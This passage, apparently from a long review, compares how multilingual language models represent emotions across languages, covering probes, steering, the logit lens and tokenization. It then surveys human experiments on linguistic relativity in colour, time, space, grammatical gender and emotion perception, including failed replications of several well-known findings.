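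The 26 categories also came from English-language research, and some of the Chinese labels do not match them closely. The label for "disgust" was *yànfán*, which is closer to being fed up, and the label for "entrapment" was *xiànjǐng*, a trap or pitfall. A difference between the languages could therefore come from the choice of label. The comparison also left out emotions without an English category, such as the Japanese *mono no aware*, a gentle sadness at how things pass.

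### Similar directions in six languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested more languages, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 and Ministral. They derived a reference vector for each emotion from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They compared these with vectors from eight collections of human writing in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Hindi, including tweets, short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

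The table gives the average cosine similarity to the reference vectors and the accuracy of probes that predicted the emotion of a text.

| Model | Similarity, English | Similarity, other languages | Probe accuracy, English | Probe accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before post-training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 47% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1, after post-training | 0.93 | 0.94 | 40% | 45% |
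| OLMo 2, before post-training | 0.88 | 0.83 | 42% | 45% |
| OLMo 2, after post-training | 0.90 | 0.89 | 47% | 45% |
| Ministral | 0.94 | 0.93 | 39% | 45% |

English has no consistent advantage. A similarity of 0.93 is hard to interpret without similarities between different emotions to compare it with. If most vectors in a model point partly in the same direction, the vector for anger in a German play could also be very similar to the reference vector for joy.

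Distances were less consistent than directions. In the post-trained OLMo 2, distances were badly distorted in 47% of layers for English and 51% for the other languages. Reichman and colleagues therefore claim that emotions are organised along similar directions across languages, but not that their geometry is identical.

The team got stronger evidence by training a small module to change a model's activations and push its reading of a text towards a chosen emotion. In Llama, the chosen emotion became the most probable answer 83% of the time in English and 84% in the other languages, up from 9% and 8%. Ministral reached 91% in English but 79% in the others. Hindi was the hardest language to steer.

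*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also found similar directions in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and a vector taken from one language worked in another. These vectors came from worked examples of emotion labelling, so the labelling task may explain part of the similarity.

Individual neurons appear less consistent across languages. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) tested a version of XLM-R, trained to label emotions in English, on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were strongly active for an emotion in all four languages, and 35% in only one. These percentages probably understate the sharing, because a neuron had to pass the activation threshold in every language to count as active in all four. Average activation patterns were much more similar,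 with correlations from 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch to 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian.

### Frustration and pride in different languages

In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) looked for both similarities and differences in how Qwen3-8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B represent emotions in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. For each language, they took the 200 most common emotion terms from personal narratives, averaged each term's activations over up to 20 passages, and linked terms with similar averages. They then used an algorithm to sort the terms into groups.

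At first, emotion words grouped mostly by language. In the middle layers, only 13% to 27% of translation pairs were in the same group, compared with 5% to 10% expected by chance. Statistically removing the general similarity between words of the same language raised this to between 61% and 81%, compared with 16% to 21% by chance. The models therefore represent both the language of an emotion word and much of its meaning.

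The languages still differed. The team compared each network with data on which emotions languages express with the same word. In all three models, Chinese fitted the pattern of its own language family relatively better than English, French and Spanish did (p = 0.011 to 0.031). But Chinese was the only language outside the Indo-European family, so the result may not apply to other distant languages.

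The team also examined *frustrated*, which earlier research on people links to anger in English and to less powerful feelings in Spanish and French. The table lists its closest neighbours in Qwen3.

| English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| annoyed | *desanimado* (discouraged) | *vexé* (offended) |
| irritated | *desesperado* (desperate) | *énervé* (irritated) |
| upset | *angustiado* (distressed) | *déçue* (disappointed) |
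| angry | *molesto* (annoyed) | *désemparé* (helpless) |
| furious | *decepcionado* (disappointed) | *furieux* (furious) |

The Spanish list fits the earlier research well, but the French one doesn't. *Furieux* is among the five closest French terms in all three models, while *furious* is among the five closest English terms only in Qwen3.

The results for pride are also mixed. Ries and colleagues expected Chinese pride to be closer to negative emotions than English pride is. In Gemma, the neighbours of the Chinese word *zìháo* include "ashamed" and "guilty", while the English neighbours are all positive. In Qwen3, the only possibly negative Chinese neighbour is *jiāo'ào*, which can mean proud or arrogant. In Ministral, "ashamed" is a neighbour in both languages and is closer to *proud* in English (0.588) than to *zìháo* in Chinese (0.477).

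### English words in the middle layers

Emotion concepts could be similar across languages because models convert everything into English, or because they use concepts that belong to no particular language. Early evidence supported the first explanation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They asked it to translate words such as the French *fleur* into Chinese, and used the logit lens to see which word each layer would produce if it were the last. The middle layers favoured the English *flower*, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the final layer.

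This could mean that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent abstract concepts, which happen to be closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method to whole sentences. When models wrote in Chinese, the English equivalent appeared in the internal layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Of the four models, Aya had the widest range of languages in its training data and Gemma had the narrowest. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than grammatical words did.

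The tokenizer may exaggerate this. The logit lens returns single tokens, so a word that is one token in English but several in Dutch is easier to detect in English. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by choosing words that were single tokens in both English and Chinese.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models with vectors such as the difference between their activations for *love* and *hate*. Vectors from English worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They conclude that models make important decisions in an English-centred space. Models may instead have learned English more precisely, so that English examples give a cleaner vector for a concept that all the languages share.

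### Shared concepts without English

Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, and it still shared features between languages, so English is not necessary for shared concepts. They leave open the possibility that a model trained mostly on English places those concepts closer to English.

They could also change a model's output language by altering a small set of features in its last layers. This suggests that choosing the output language is partly separate from choosing what to say. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) copied activations from a prompt about one concept into a different prompt. The copied concept reliably appeared in the output only if the activations came from roughly the first fourteen layers.

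In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and opposition became active each time, and the model then expressed the idea of largeness in the language of the question. Anthropic also found that larger models shared more features across languages.

Models can also explicitly translate into English as they work. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could call a translation tool while working on tasks in different languages. It found that, after controlling for the length of the agents' work, removing the tool made their behaviour less consistent between languages, mainly in the models that had relied on it most. Some agreement between languages may therefore depend on translation into English, even if a model also has shared concepts internally.

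The results for emotions best fit a shared set of concepts that leans towards English in some models. If models converted emotion words completely into English, we would not expect *frustrado* and *frustrated* to have such different neighbours. But the middle layers may lean towards English and still keep some differences between languages.

### What else could make emotions look similar

Translated text could teach a model to represent each emotion similarly across languages. If the training data contains many novels, subtitles and websites in several languages, it repeatedly links the same feelings to the same situations in each language. Training on matching translations made the moral scores that Hämmerl and colleagues measured much more similar across languages. The 12-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained developed shared features from ordinary web text, so a deliberately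 translated collection isn't necessary. But ordinary web text contains translations too. Removing as many of them as possible and retraining the models would show how much they matter.

English-derived labels create similarity at a later stage. Ries and colleagues counted two terms as a translation pair if the model translated both into the same English word. Their high matching rate therefore applies to emotions the model can name in English, and it provides little evidence about emotions with no close English equivalent.

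The same team tested English labels more directly. They trained probes to predict valence from French, Spanish and Chinese activations, once with ratings from each language's own word list and once with the English ratings of the translated terms. They then compared how compactly each set of ratings could be encoded using the activations. The English ratings were easier to recover in French and Spanish, but usually not in Chinese.

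The apparent English lean in French may reflect poor labels, because the French word list didn't come strictly from native speakers. Its valence scores had a standard deviation of only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the English list. The Spanish results are better evidence for an English lean, since the Spanish list came from native speakers and had a standard deviation of 0.28, but it covered only 80% of the terms.

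Valence may explain much of the remaining similarity. Suppose that in each of two languages, pleasant emotions sit around +1 and unpleasant ones around −1, with equal numbers of each. Within each group, the emotions' positions vary independently between the languages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The positions in the two languages would still correlate at 0.8, even though the languages share only the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A stricter comparison would remove valence and then test whether pride, shame and frustration are still arranged the same way in both languages.

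The similarity is weaker for arousal than for valence, and both Wu and colleagues and Ries and colleagues found arousal harder to recover. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), which compared the words associated with emotion ratings, also found clearer differences between languages in arousal. For dominance, or the sense of control, Polish associations centred on violence and political power, while English ones concerned domestic life and bureaucracy. The paper presents these findings as exploratory.

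*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that five models arranged 21 emotions in much the same way, but its data could not show whether the similarity came from the models' design, their training objective or the way human language describes emotion.

### Emotion words split into several tokens

Tokenization could affect all these comparisons, and the studies handle split words in different ways.

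| Study | What the researchers measured | Treatment of split words |
|---|---|---|
| Ries and colleagues, networks | Emotion words in context | Average over the word's tokens |
| Ries and colleagues, probes | Emotion words in context | Last token only |
| Wu and colleagues | Individual words | Not stated |
| Reichman and colleagues | Whole sentences | Average over all tokens |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Whole stories | Average from the 50th token onwards |
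| Singh and colleagues | Whole sentences | One summary vector |

Averaging the vectors of a word's tokens can distort the word's meaning. The models that Ries and colleagues studied process text from left to right, so the vector for a word's first token doesn't reflect the rest of the word. The average therefore mixes the last token's vector, which reflects the whole word, with earlier vectors that reflect only part of it. Languages whose words are split more often have more of these partial vectors.

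Shared endings are another possible problem. Four of the five closest Spanish neighbours of *frustrado* in Qwen3 also end in *-ado*. If the tokenizer makes that ending a separate token, averaging could bring these words closer together for reasons unrelated to frustration. The ending can't be the whole explanation, because *enojado* (angry) shares it and isn't among the five. Repeating the analysis with only the last token wouldn't solve this, since the ending might then have even more influence.

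None of these studies separates the effect of splitting a word into tokens from the effect of its meaning. Researchers could compare emotion words that the tokenizer keeps whole with equally common ones in the same language that it splits. They could also repeat the network analysis on the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenizers. If *frustrado* had the same neighbours in all of them, tokenization would be an unlikely explanation for those neighbours.

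### From emotion concepts to responses

A model can represent an emotion in a culturally specific way and still respond to it the same way everywhere. Havaldar and colleagues (2023) tested both representations and responses in *Multilingual Language Models Are Not Multicultural*, and found that XLM-R's representations leaned towards English and that ChatGPT's answers reflected Western norms even when the prompt was in another language. Ries and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that models capture cultural variation in emotion, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. The models Havaldar and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

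More recently, Woojin Lee and colleagues (2025) also reported a gap in cultural empathy in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, using a benchmark of empathetic dialogues. Ries and colleagues cite evidence that language models classify depression less reliably in some language communities than in others. This difference in reliability could matter more to a user than a small shift in the neighbours of an emotion word.

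Shared features don't guarantee accurate emotion recognition. The XLM-R model that Singh and colleagues studied had similar average activations across languages, but its F1 scores for six emotion labels were only 0.35 in Arabic, 0.42 in Japanese, 0.43 in Dutch and 0.44 in Slovenian. It had learned the labels only from English examples, which may have limited its performance in all four languages.

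Steering experiments show that emotion representations can influence a response, but they don't show that the response suits the culture. For example, Wu and colleagues tried to steer a Chinese answer about winning a Nobel Prize from satisfaction towards confusion, but the model described overwhelming loneliness instead. Even if steering successfully shifted an answer towards pride, that wouldn't show whether a Chinese reader would find the pride admirable or arrogant.

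Researchers could describe to Gemma, in Chinese and English, a student who publicly celebrates a top exam result, then ask how the classmates feel and whether the student should apologise. Speakers of each language would answer the same questions. If Gemma's link between *zìháo* and shame affects its judgement, weakening that link in its activations should change its Chinese answers more than its English ones. If the answers stay the same, the difference between the emotion networks has little effect on this moral judgement.

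## Human experiments on colour, time, space and gender

Psychologists and linguists have tested for decades whether people who speak different languages also think differently. Most studies compare groups that differ in schooling, surroundings and customs as well as language, so it is hard to isolate the effect of language. Other teams have also tried and failed to replicate several of the best-known findings.

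### What Whorf claimed

Benjamin Lee Whorf studied linguistics with Edward Sapir while working for a fire insurance company, and one of his best examples comes from that job. Workers were careful around full petrol drums but smoked near "empty" ones, which still held explosive vapour. Whorf thought the word "empty" had misled them.

Whorf's writing supports both a strong and a weak version of linguistic relativity. In 1940 he wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages," which suggests that a language fixes the categories its speakers can think with. In the same year he wrote, more cautiously, that different grammars point their users towards different types of observation.

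The strong version, often called linguistic determinism, predicts that people can't learn a distinction their language lacks, or can learn it only with great difficulty. Early work with the Dani of New Guinea, whose language has two colour words, provided strong evidence against it. Boroditsky (2001) recounts in *Does Language Shape Thought?* that the Dani had little trouble learning the English colour categories, and that researchers in the field have long abandoned the strong version.

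The weak version is harder to test because it allows an effect of almost any size. Lucy (2014), in *Methodological approaches in the study of linguistic relativity*, says researchers must identify a real difference in meaning between two languages, derive a specific prediction about thinking from it, and make rival explanations unlikely. The last requirement is the hardest to meet because a group's customs could produce both its way of speaking and its way of thinking.

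The weak version could mean that words help with a task only while a person is silently using them, or that years of speaking a language change how people see and remember even when they can't use the words. Researchers try to distinguish these claims with verbal interference, in which participants rehearse, for example, a string of digits during the main task. If a difference between language groups then disappears, it probably depended on silent naming.

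### Russian blues

English speakers can call both a summer sky and a navy uniform blue. Russian has no single word that covers both, so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones.

Many earlier colour experiments asked people to remember colours or to say which two of three chips belonged together. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Steven Pinker objected that people who have no idea what the experimenter wants may simply pair the chips that share a name. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) therefore used a task with a right answer. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower two matched it exactly. All three squares stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember a colour.

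The final analysis included 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers from the Boston area. In some trials, the participant's own boundary between light and dark blue separated the wrong answer from the right one, and in others both were on the same side. The table shows how much faster people made the harder comparisons when the boundary separated the two shades.

| Task done at the same time | Russian speakers | English speakers |
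|---|---|---|
| None | 124 ms faster | 14 ms faster |
| Remembering a pattern of squares | 109 ms faster | 11 ms faster |
| Rehearsing eight digits | 64 ms slower | 3 ms faster |

The 124-millisecond advantage was about a tenth of Russian speakers' response time, or roughly 0.57 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. When the shades were further apart, the boundary made no difference. Rehearsing digits removed the advantage but remembering a pattern didn't, which suggests that Russian speakers were silently using the colour words. Winawer and colleagues also took this as evidence against a permanent change in early vision, because rehearsing digits shouldn't undo such a change.

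With no second task, Russian speakers were faster but less accurate on hard comparisons across the boundary, choosing correctly in 87% of them, compared with 93% of hard comparisons within a category. Winawer and colleagues ran further checks and concluded that trading accuracy for speed couldn't explain the main pattern.

### A failed repeat with more trials

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, suspected that Winawer's team had mistaken a general difficulty with dark blues for an advantage at the boundary. The team had only four trials for each pair of colours and averaged over pairs that may not have been equally hard. Darker blues can be harder to tell apart against a light background. Russian speakers were also 147 milliseconds slower overall than English speakers, and slow responders tend to show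 larger differences between easy and hard trials.

The team compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 controls in Aberdeen, using 40 trials for each pair, and found no reliable advantage at the boundary in either group. A second, preregistered experiment tested 20 people in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. They took about 567 milliseconds on average to respond, and the boundary again made no significant difference (p = 0.68).

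Neither experiment copied the original exactly. The Aberdeen monitor couldn't show five of the original 20 blues, and the team left out the easier comparisons and the verbal interference. Nearly all the Russian speakers in Aberdeen spoke three languages, and seven of the 18 controls had a first language other than English. The result also depended somewhat on the analysis. When the team kept very slow answers and gave everyone the same boundary, Russian speakers responded faster at that boundary (p = 0.045), but so did the combined sample.

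The dark-blue explanation is also incomplete. If dark shades slowed people down for purely visual reasons, they should still have done so while people rehearsed digits, yet rehearsing removed the difference. Martinovic and colleagues didn't test digit rehearsal, so they can't say whether it would have mattered in their version. The original interference result therefore still needs an explanation, though it comes from only 21 Russian speakers.

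Language did affect naming. Russian speakers switched more abruptly between *siniy* and *goluboy* than controls did between "dark blue" and "light blue". But the boundary between the two Russian words moved when the experimenters showed more light or more dark shades, while the boundary between *goluboy* and green did not.

Verbal interference is also a less precise test than it seems. *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (Kapelle and Flecken, 2025) reviewed 72 experimental papers on language and colour. Verbal interference reduced the effect of colour categories fairly consistently when participants had to remember a colour, but inconsistently when they didn't. Holding digits in mind over several trials is hard, so it may disrupt attention or memory in general and not just access to words. Only 14 of the 72 papers compared speakers of different languages, and samples were mostly small.

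### Brain responses to light and dark

Another experiment seemed to show that colour words affect vision before people have time to name anything. Guillaume Thierry and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of English speakers and Greek speakers, who also have two basic words for blue. In the Greek speakers, an unexpected change between light and dark blue produced a larger early response than a change between light and dark green. The English speakers showed no such difference.

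Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*, repeated the procedure with 27 Russian speakers and the same colours. The response to blue was no larger than the response to green. The data were about 3.3 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Lightness did affect the response, which was stronger for light shades of both blue and green.

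Another experiment in that paper, preregistered and with 25 participants, switched between red and green. English speakers put these in different categories, but the switch produced no reliable early response when the colours were equally light and vivid. If even red and green don't register as different categories in this signal, we can't learn much from it about two kinds of blue. The original estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost no effect to a large one.

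For colour, the evidence now favours an influence that comes and goes with the task. This fits poorly with *Linguistic Skill and Stimulus-Driven Attention* (Ansorge, Baier and Choi, 2022), which argues that a native language trains attention so thoroughly that its influence becomes automatic and hard to suppress. Even a reliable difference at the Russian boundary between light and dark blue would not establish the direction of cause. In BioEd Online's *Seeing blues*, a critic asked whether Russian speakers see light blue as distinct because they have a word for it, or have the word because they see it as distinct.

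### Vertical time in Mandarin

English speakers describe time using front and back, as in "putting the past behind us" and "looking forward to the weekend". Mandarin speakers do this too, but they also regularly use up and down, so last month is the "up" month and next month is the "down" month.

Boroditsky tested whether this habit affects thought with 26 native English speakers and 20 native Mandarin speakers at Stanford. Everyone worked in English, so translation could not change the meaning of the instructions. Participants answered questions about pictures in which one object was ahead of another or above it, then judged a statement such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers confirmed the statement faster after vertical pictures than after horizontal ones, while English speakers showed the opposite pattern. In a further experiment, English speakers who had just learned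 to talk about time vertically behaved like the Mandarin speakers.

The finding became famous, but later studies repeatedly failed to replicate it. January and Kako (2007), in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity*, reported six failed attempts and concluded that the original study did not support Whorf. In the same year, Jenn-Yeu Chen reported four more failures and found that horizontal metaphors for time outnumber vertical ones even in Chinese. Tse and Altarriba (2008), in *Evidence Against Linguistic Relativity in Chinese and English*, also found evidence against the effect.

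Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011), in *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, conceded that the original task gave inconsistent results, including in their own laboratory. They blamed its design, in which the horizontal pictures showed objects side by side but described them as "ahead" or "behind", mixing left-right with front-back. They also criticised Chen's comparison, which included 73 Mandarin speakers but only 14 English speakers, all living in Taiwan. They pointed out that, by Chen's own count, vertical metaphors made up 36% of the spatial metaphors for time in written Mandarin, far more than in English.

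In their new task, participants saw two photographs, for example of Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed one key if the second showed an earlier time and another if it showed a later one. The keys were either side by side or one above the other, and their meanings swapped halfway through. The team tested 181 people and analysed data from 171. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

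| Group and key layout | "Earlier" on the left or top | "Earlier" on the right or bottom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, side by side | 1,108 | 1,396 | 288 |
| English, one above the other | 1,362 | 1,345 | −17 |
| Mandarin, side by side | 1,450 | 1,682 | 232 |
| Mandarin, one above the other | 1,475 | 1,645 | 170 |

Only Mandarin speakers were faster with "earlier" at the top (p = 0.02), and the difference between the language groups was significant (p = 0.017). Mandarin speakers were slower overall, but that alone wouldn't explain why only they showed a vertical effect while the other group showed a slightly larger horizontal effect.

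This supports a narrower claim than the one from 2001. Mandarin speakers used left-to-right time as much as vertical time, so they seem to have vertical time as an extra arrangement but no general preference for it. The result also doesn't show that speech is the cause, because people learn to lay out time from calendars and the direction of writing too. The team included only Mandarin speakers who said they read horizontally, which reduces that problem but doesn't rule out other cultural habits. Fuhrman, McCormick and colleagues (2011) therefore treat language and culture as joint influences in *How Linguistic and Cultural Forces Shape Conceptions of Time*.

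### Uphill and downhill in Tseltal

In the mountain community of Tenejapa in southern Mexico, speakers of Tseltal, a Mayan language, usually say that a cup is uphill or downhill of a plate rather than to its left, even on a level table. "Uphill" there means roughly south, so the description stays the same when the speaker turns around.

Stephen Levinson, Penelope Brown and their colleagues based an experiment on this. Participants memorised a row of toy animals on a table, turned 180 degrees to face another table, and were asked to set up the row again "the same". If the animals had been heading to the participant's right, which was north, it was now correct to make them head either right or north. Dutch speakers usually kept them heading right, while Tseltal speakers usually kept them heading north. Levinson's group found similar matches between speech and memory in other communities, and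 the differences were large, with most people in a group choosing the same way.

Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman replied in *Turning the tables* (2002) that surroundings could explain the contrast. The Dutch participants had worked indoors, and the Tseltal speakers lived in a small community on a slope that everyone knew. Li and Gleitman gave American students a similar task and changed the landmarks. The students mostly kept the animals in the same left-to-right order when the blinds were drawn. Many arranged them relative to a toy duck pond when it was placed at one end of the tables, so speakers of one language could produce either pattern.

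In *Returning the tables* (2002), Levinson, Kita and colleagues answered that "towards the pond" isn't a compass direction. A person who remembers that the animals face the pond is relating one object to another, which speakers of all these languages do. When the team changed the set-up so that the two strategies gave different answers, Dutch participants did not switch to compass-like directions.

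Later experiments removed the ambiguity in the word "same". For *Spatial reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans* (2011), Li, Abarbanell and colleagues gave Tseltal speakers problems with only one correct solution. Some problems required them to track positions relative to their own bodies, although Tseltal speakers rarely describe positions that way. Others required them to track positions relative to the surroundings. They solved the body-based problems easily, and generally more reliably than the others. So speaking Tseltal doesn't prevent a person from thinking in terms of left and right.

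In *Plasticity of human spatial cognition* (2011), Haun, Rapold and colleagues told Dutch children and children from a Namibian community that favours compass-like terms to use the strategy their group normally avoided. The children had trouble switching, and their performance suffered. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Tracking an object relative to one's own body may be easy for everyone, while deliberately rebuilding a whole row by an unfamiliar rule takes practice. But the Dutch and Namibian children also differed in how they lived and moved around, so the practice may have come from those differences rather than from language.

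### Keys, bridges and grammatical gender

The word for "key" is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, and the reverse is true for "bridge". In a widely quoted chapter, *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics* (2003), Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips reported that, in English, German speakers described keys with words like "hard" and "jagged", whereas Spanish speakers used words like "lovely" and "tiny". The German speakers described bridges in more feminine terms than the Spanish speakers did.

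The chapter described that experiment only briefly, and the full report never appeared. Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch tried to replicate its result in 2014 and failed.

*Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity* (2019), a review by Samuel, Cole and Eacott, covered 43 pieces of research with 5,895 participants. Support for an effect of grammatical gender on thought depended strongly on the task, and much of it came from results with an equally good alternative explanation. In some experiments, participants are asked whether a cartoon object should have a man's or a woman's voice. A fork has no sex, so a Spanish speaker who needs some basis for an answer may well use the noun's grammatical gender. This is the same objection Pinker made about colour chips, and it is stronger here because the question has no right answer.

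Even a subtle effect on adjectives might come only from associations between words. A Spanish speaker who reads "bridge" may think of *el puente*, and the masculine article may bring other masculine words to mind. To show that the speaker's idea of bridges has changed, researchers would need to find an effect in a task that uses pictures, doesn't mention gender, and gives the speaker no opportunity to name the object. Samuel and colleagues doubt whether grammatical gender is a useful way to study linguistic relativity.

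### Future tense and saving

The economist Keith Chen looked for effects outside the laboratory. English speakers normally mark the future, as in "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), Chen proposed that grammar which separates the future from the present makes the future feel more distant, so people save less for it. In survey data from many countries, speakers of languages that don't require future marking were about 31% more likely to have saved in a given year than similar families in the same country whose languages do require it.

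But related languages are not independent cases, because they inherit grammar from a common ancestor and their speakers often inherit customs along with it. In an invented example, five of ten languages mark the future, and speakers of the other five save more. If the ten languages were independent, a perfect match in the predicted direction would occur by chance once in 252 times. If they instead formed two families of five, each of which inherited both its grammar and its attitude to money from a single ancestor, there would be only two independent cases, and the match would occur by chance half the time.

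Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Comparing families within one country doesn't remove it, because migrants bring customs as well as grammar. Chen later tested the finding for this problem with Seán Roberts and James Winters. Their *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015) reports that the link generally weakened once they allowed for shared history and geography. It remained in several tests but wasn't significant in the strictest ones. They recommend experiments or case studies rather than more correlations between countries.

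### Critics and defenders

Critics of linguistic relativity mostly accept that language has some effect on thinking but deny that the effect is important. Pinker called the usual findings banal, since people who store both an image and a name will remember a colour better. De Cruz (2009) quotes the philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who similarly say that the clear influence of language is simply that it supplies most of our concepts. In *The Language Hoax* (2014), the linguist John McWhorter argues that differences of milliseconds don't amount to a different view of the world. He adds that anyone who credits Russian speakers with a richer sense of blue should also be willing to call speakers of languages with fewer distinctions duller, which hardly anyone wants to do.

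Lila Gleitman and Anna Papafragou argue that people use language as a tool during a task, especially when the instructions are vague or there is a lot to remember, but that their underlying concepts stay the same. Experiments on how people remember events fit this view well. Casasanto (2016) reports in *Linguistic Relativity* that differences between language groups disappeared when participants did a second task involving words, but not when the second task was non-verbal.

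The psychologist Gary Lupyan draws the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. Under Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis, seeing something green activates the word "green", which strengthens the features that green things share, so two shades of green look more alike while the word is active. Interfering with the word should therefore remove the effect. Lupyan doesn't think this makes the effect trivial, because people outside laboratories normally have their words available.

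Terry Regier and Yang Xu explain why the effects come and go. In *The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis and inference under uncertainty* (2017), they argue that people fall back on the categories of their language when their other information is poor. A simple model of colour memory shows how:

estimate = w × remembered shade + (1 − w) × typical shade of the category

w = category variance ÷ (category variance + memory variance)

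Suppose a person sees shade 8 on a scale of 20 blues, and their typical *goluboy* is shade 5, with a category variance of 4. While the colour is in view, the memory variance might be only 0.25, so w, the weight on the remembered shade, is 0.94 and the estimate is 7.8. If a delay raises the memory variance to 4, w falls to 0.5 and the estimate moves to 6.5, halfway to the typical shade. If a speaker's language puts the typical blue elsewhere, their estimate would move toward that shade instead.

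Much of the evidence fits this account. Verbal interference had its most consistent effects in colour tasks that relied on memory, and Tseltal and Dutch speakers differed most when "the same" had two meanings. The Russian speakers' advantage fits less easily because the squares stayed in view, although it appeared only when the shades were hard to tell apart.

### Which effects survive

The best-supported effects are preferences in tasks with more than one reasonable answer. Tseltal and Dutch speakers tend to rebuild a row of animals differently. In studies that Boroditsky and colleagues cite, 42% of Mandarin speakers laid out time vertically when pointing to events around their bodies, compared with 5% of English speakers. These differences are large, but participants can choose such answers deliberately, and language may be only one of several causes.

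Effects on speed are smaller and less well established. The vertical effect in Mandarin was 170 milliseconds on responses of about 1.5 seconds, and it depends on a task designed after the earlier one failed. The Russian advantage was 124 milliseconds in the original experiment and indistinguishable from zero in the two later ones. The case for an early, automatic effect of colour words on the brain has lost its main evidence. Claims about grammatical gender are weaker still, except in tasks that strongly encourage people to use their grammar.

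A few results suggest that language can have a more lasting effect. Dutch speakers call musical notes high or low, and Farsi speakers call them thin or thick. In *The Thickness of Musical Pitch* (2013), Dolscheid, Shayan and colleagues asked people to sing back notes they heard while looking at lines. The height of a line distorted the notes that Dutch speakers sang, and its thickness distorted those of Farsi speakers. The Dutch pattern persisted under verbal interference. Dutch speakers who practised describing notes as thick or thin then responded like Farsi speakers, which is better evidence that language causes the difference than a comparison between countries.

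Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic Relativity*, found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought or overwrites distinctions that people already make. They did find support for the more modest idea that a language can make some distinctions hard to ignore. The newer colour experiments are reason for caution about even this idea. Kapelle and Flecken recommend a large collaboration between laboratories that would systematically vary the task, the memory load and the interference, with enough participants to detect a small effect.

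## Human experiments on emotion and moral choice

Psychologists have also tested whether language affects how people perceive emotions and resolve moral dilemmas. Emotion words seem to help people sort feelings into kinds, although people can also distinguish feelings they have no separate words for. People are often more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read a moral dilemma in a language they learned later. This "foreign-language effect" is fairly well established for one famous dilemma, but it is probably smaller than the early studies suggested, and its cause is disputed.

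### Repeating "anger" until it loses its meaning

A word repeated aloud many times soon starts to sound like noise, an effect called semantic satiation. In *Language and the Perception of Emotion*, Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues (2006) used it to make emotion words temporarily harder to access. In their first two studies, people took longer to categorise an emotional face after repeating the matching word, such as "anger". In the third, they were less accurate. The task could be as simple as deciding whether two scowling faces showed the same emotion, which doesn't require naming the emotion.

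In a later review, Lindquist acknowledges that the repetition might have disrupted the matching task without changing how participants perceived the faces. A follow-up, described in *The role of language in emotion*, therefore used priming, in which people respond faster to a picture they have already seen. Participants repeated either a relevant emotion word or an unrelated word such as "idea" 30 times, then saw a face. Repeating the emotion word reduced the priming effect when the same face appeared again. Both groups did the same amount of repeating, so tiredness or boredom is an unlikely explanation.

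In 2014, Lindquist, Maria Gendron and colleagues studied a more lasting loss of meaning in three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. Healthy people sorted photographs of faces into piles for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and neutral expressions. The patients mostly sorted them into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles. They could still see that a face looked unhappy, but they no longer separated anger from fear or sadness.

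Three patients is a very small sample, and semantic dementia damages concepts as well as the words for them. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found that 12 patients with semantic dementia did about as badly on three tests of facial emotion as 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease. So a patient's difficulty recognizing emotions in faces doesn't by itself show that missing words are the cause.

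### Sorting faces in Namibia and matching them in Mexico

In another 2014 study, Gendron and colleagues gave the sorting task to Americans and to the Himba, a herding people in north-western Namibia. The Americans' piles roughly followed the usual English emotion categories, but the Himba's didn't. When the researchers supplied emotion words as cues, both groups' piles moved closer to those categories, though clear differences remained. The effect of the cues is better evidence about the role of words than the difference between the groups, because the Himba and the Americans differ in much more than language.

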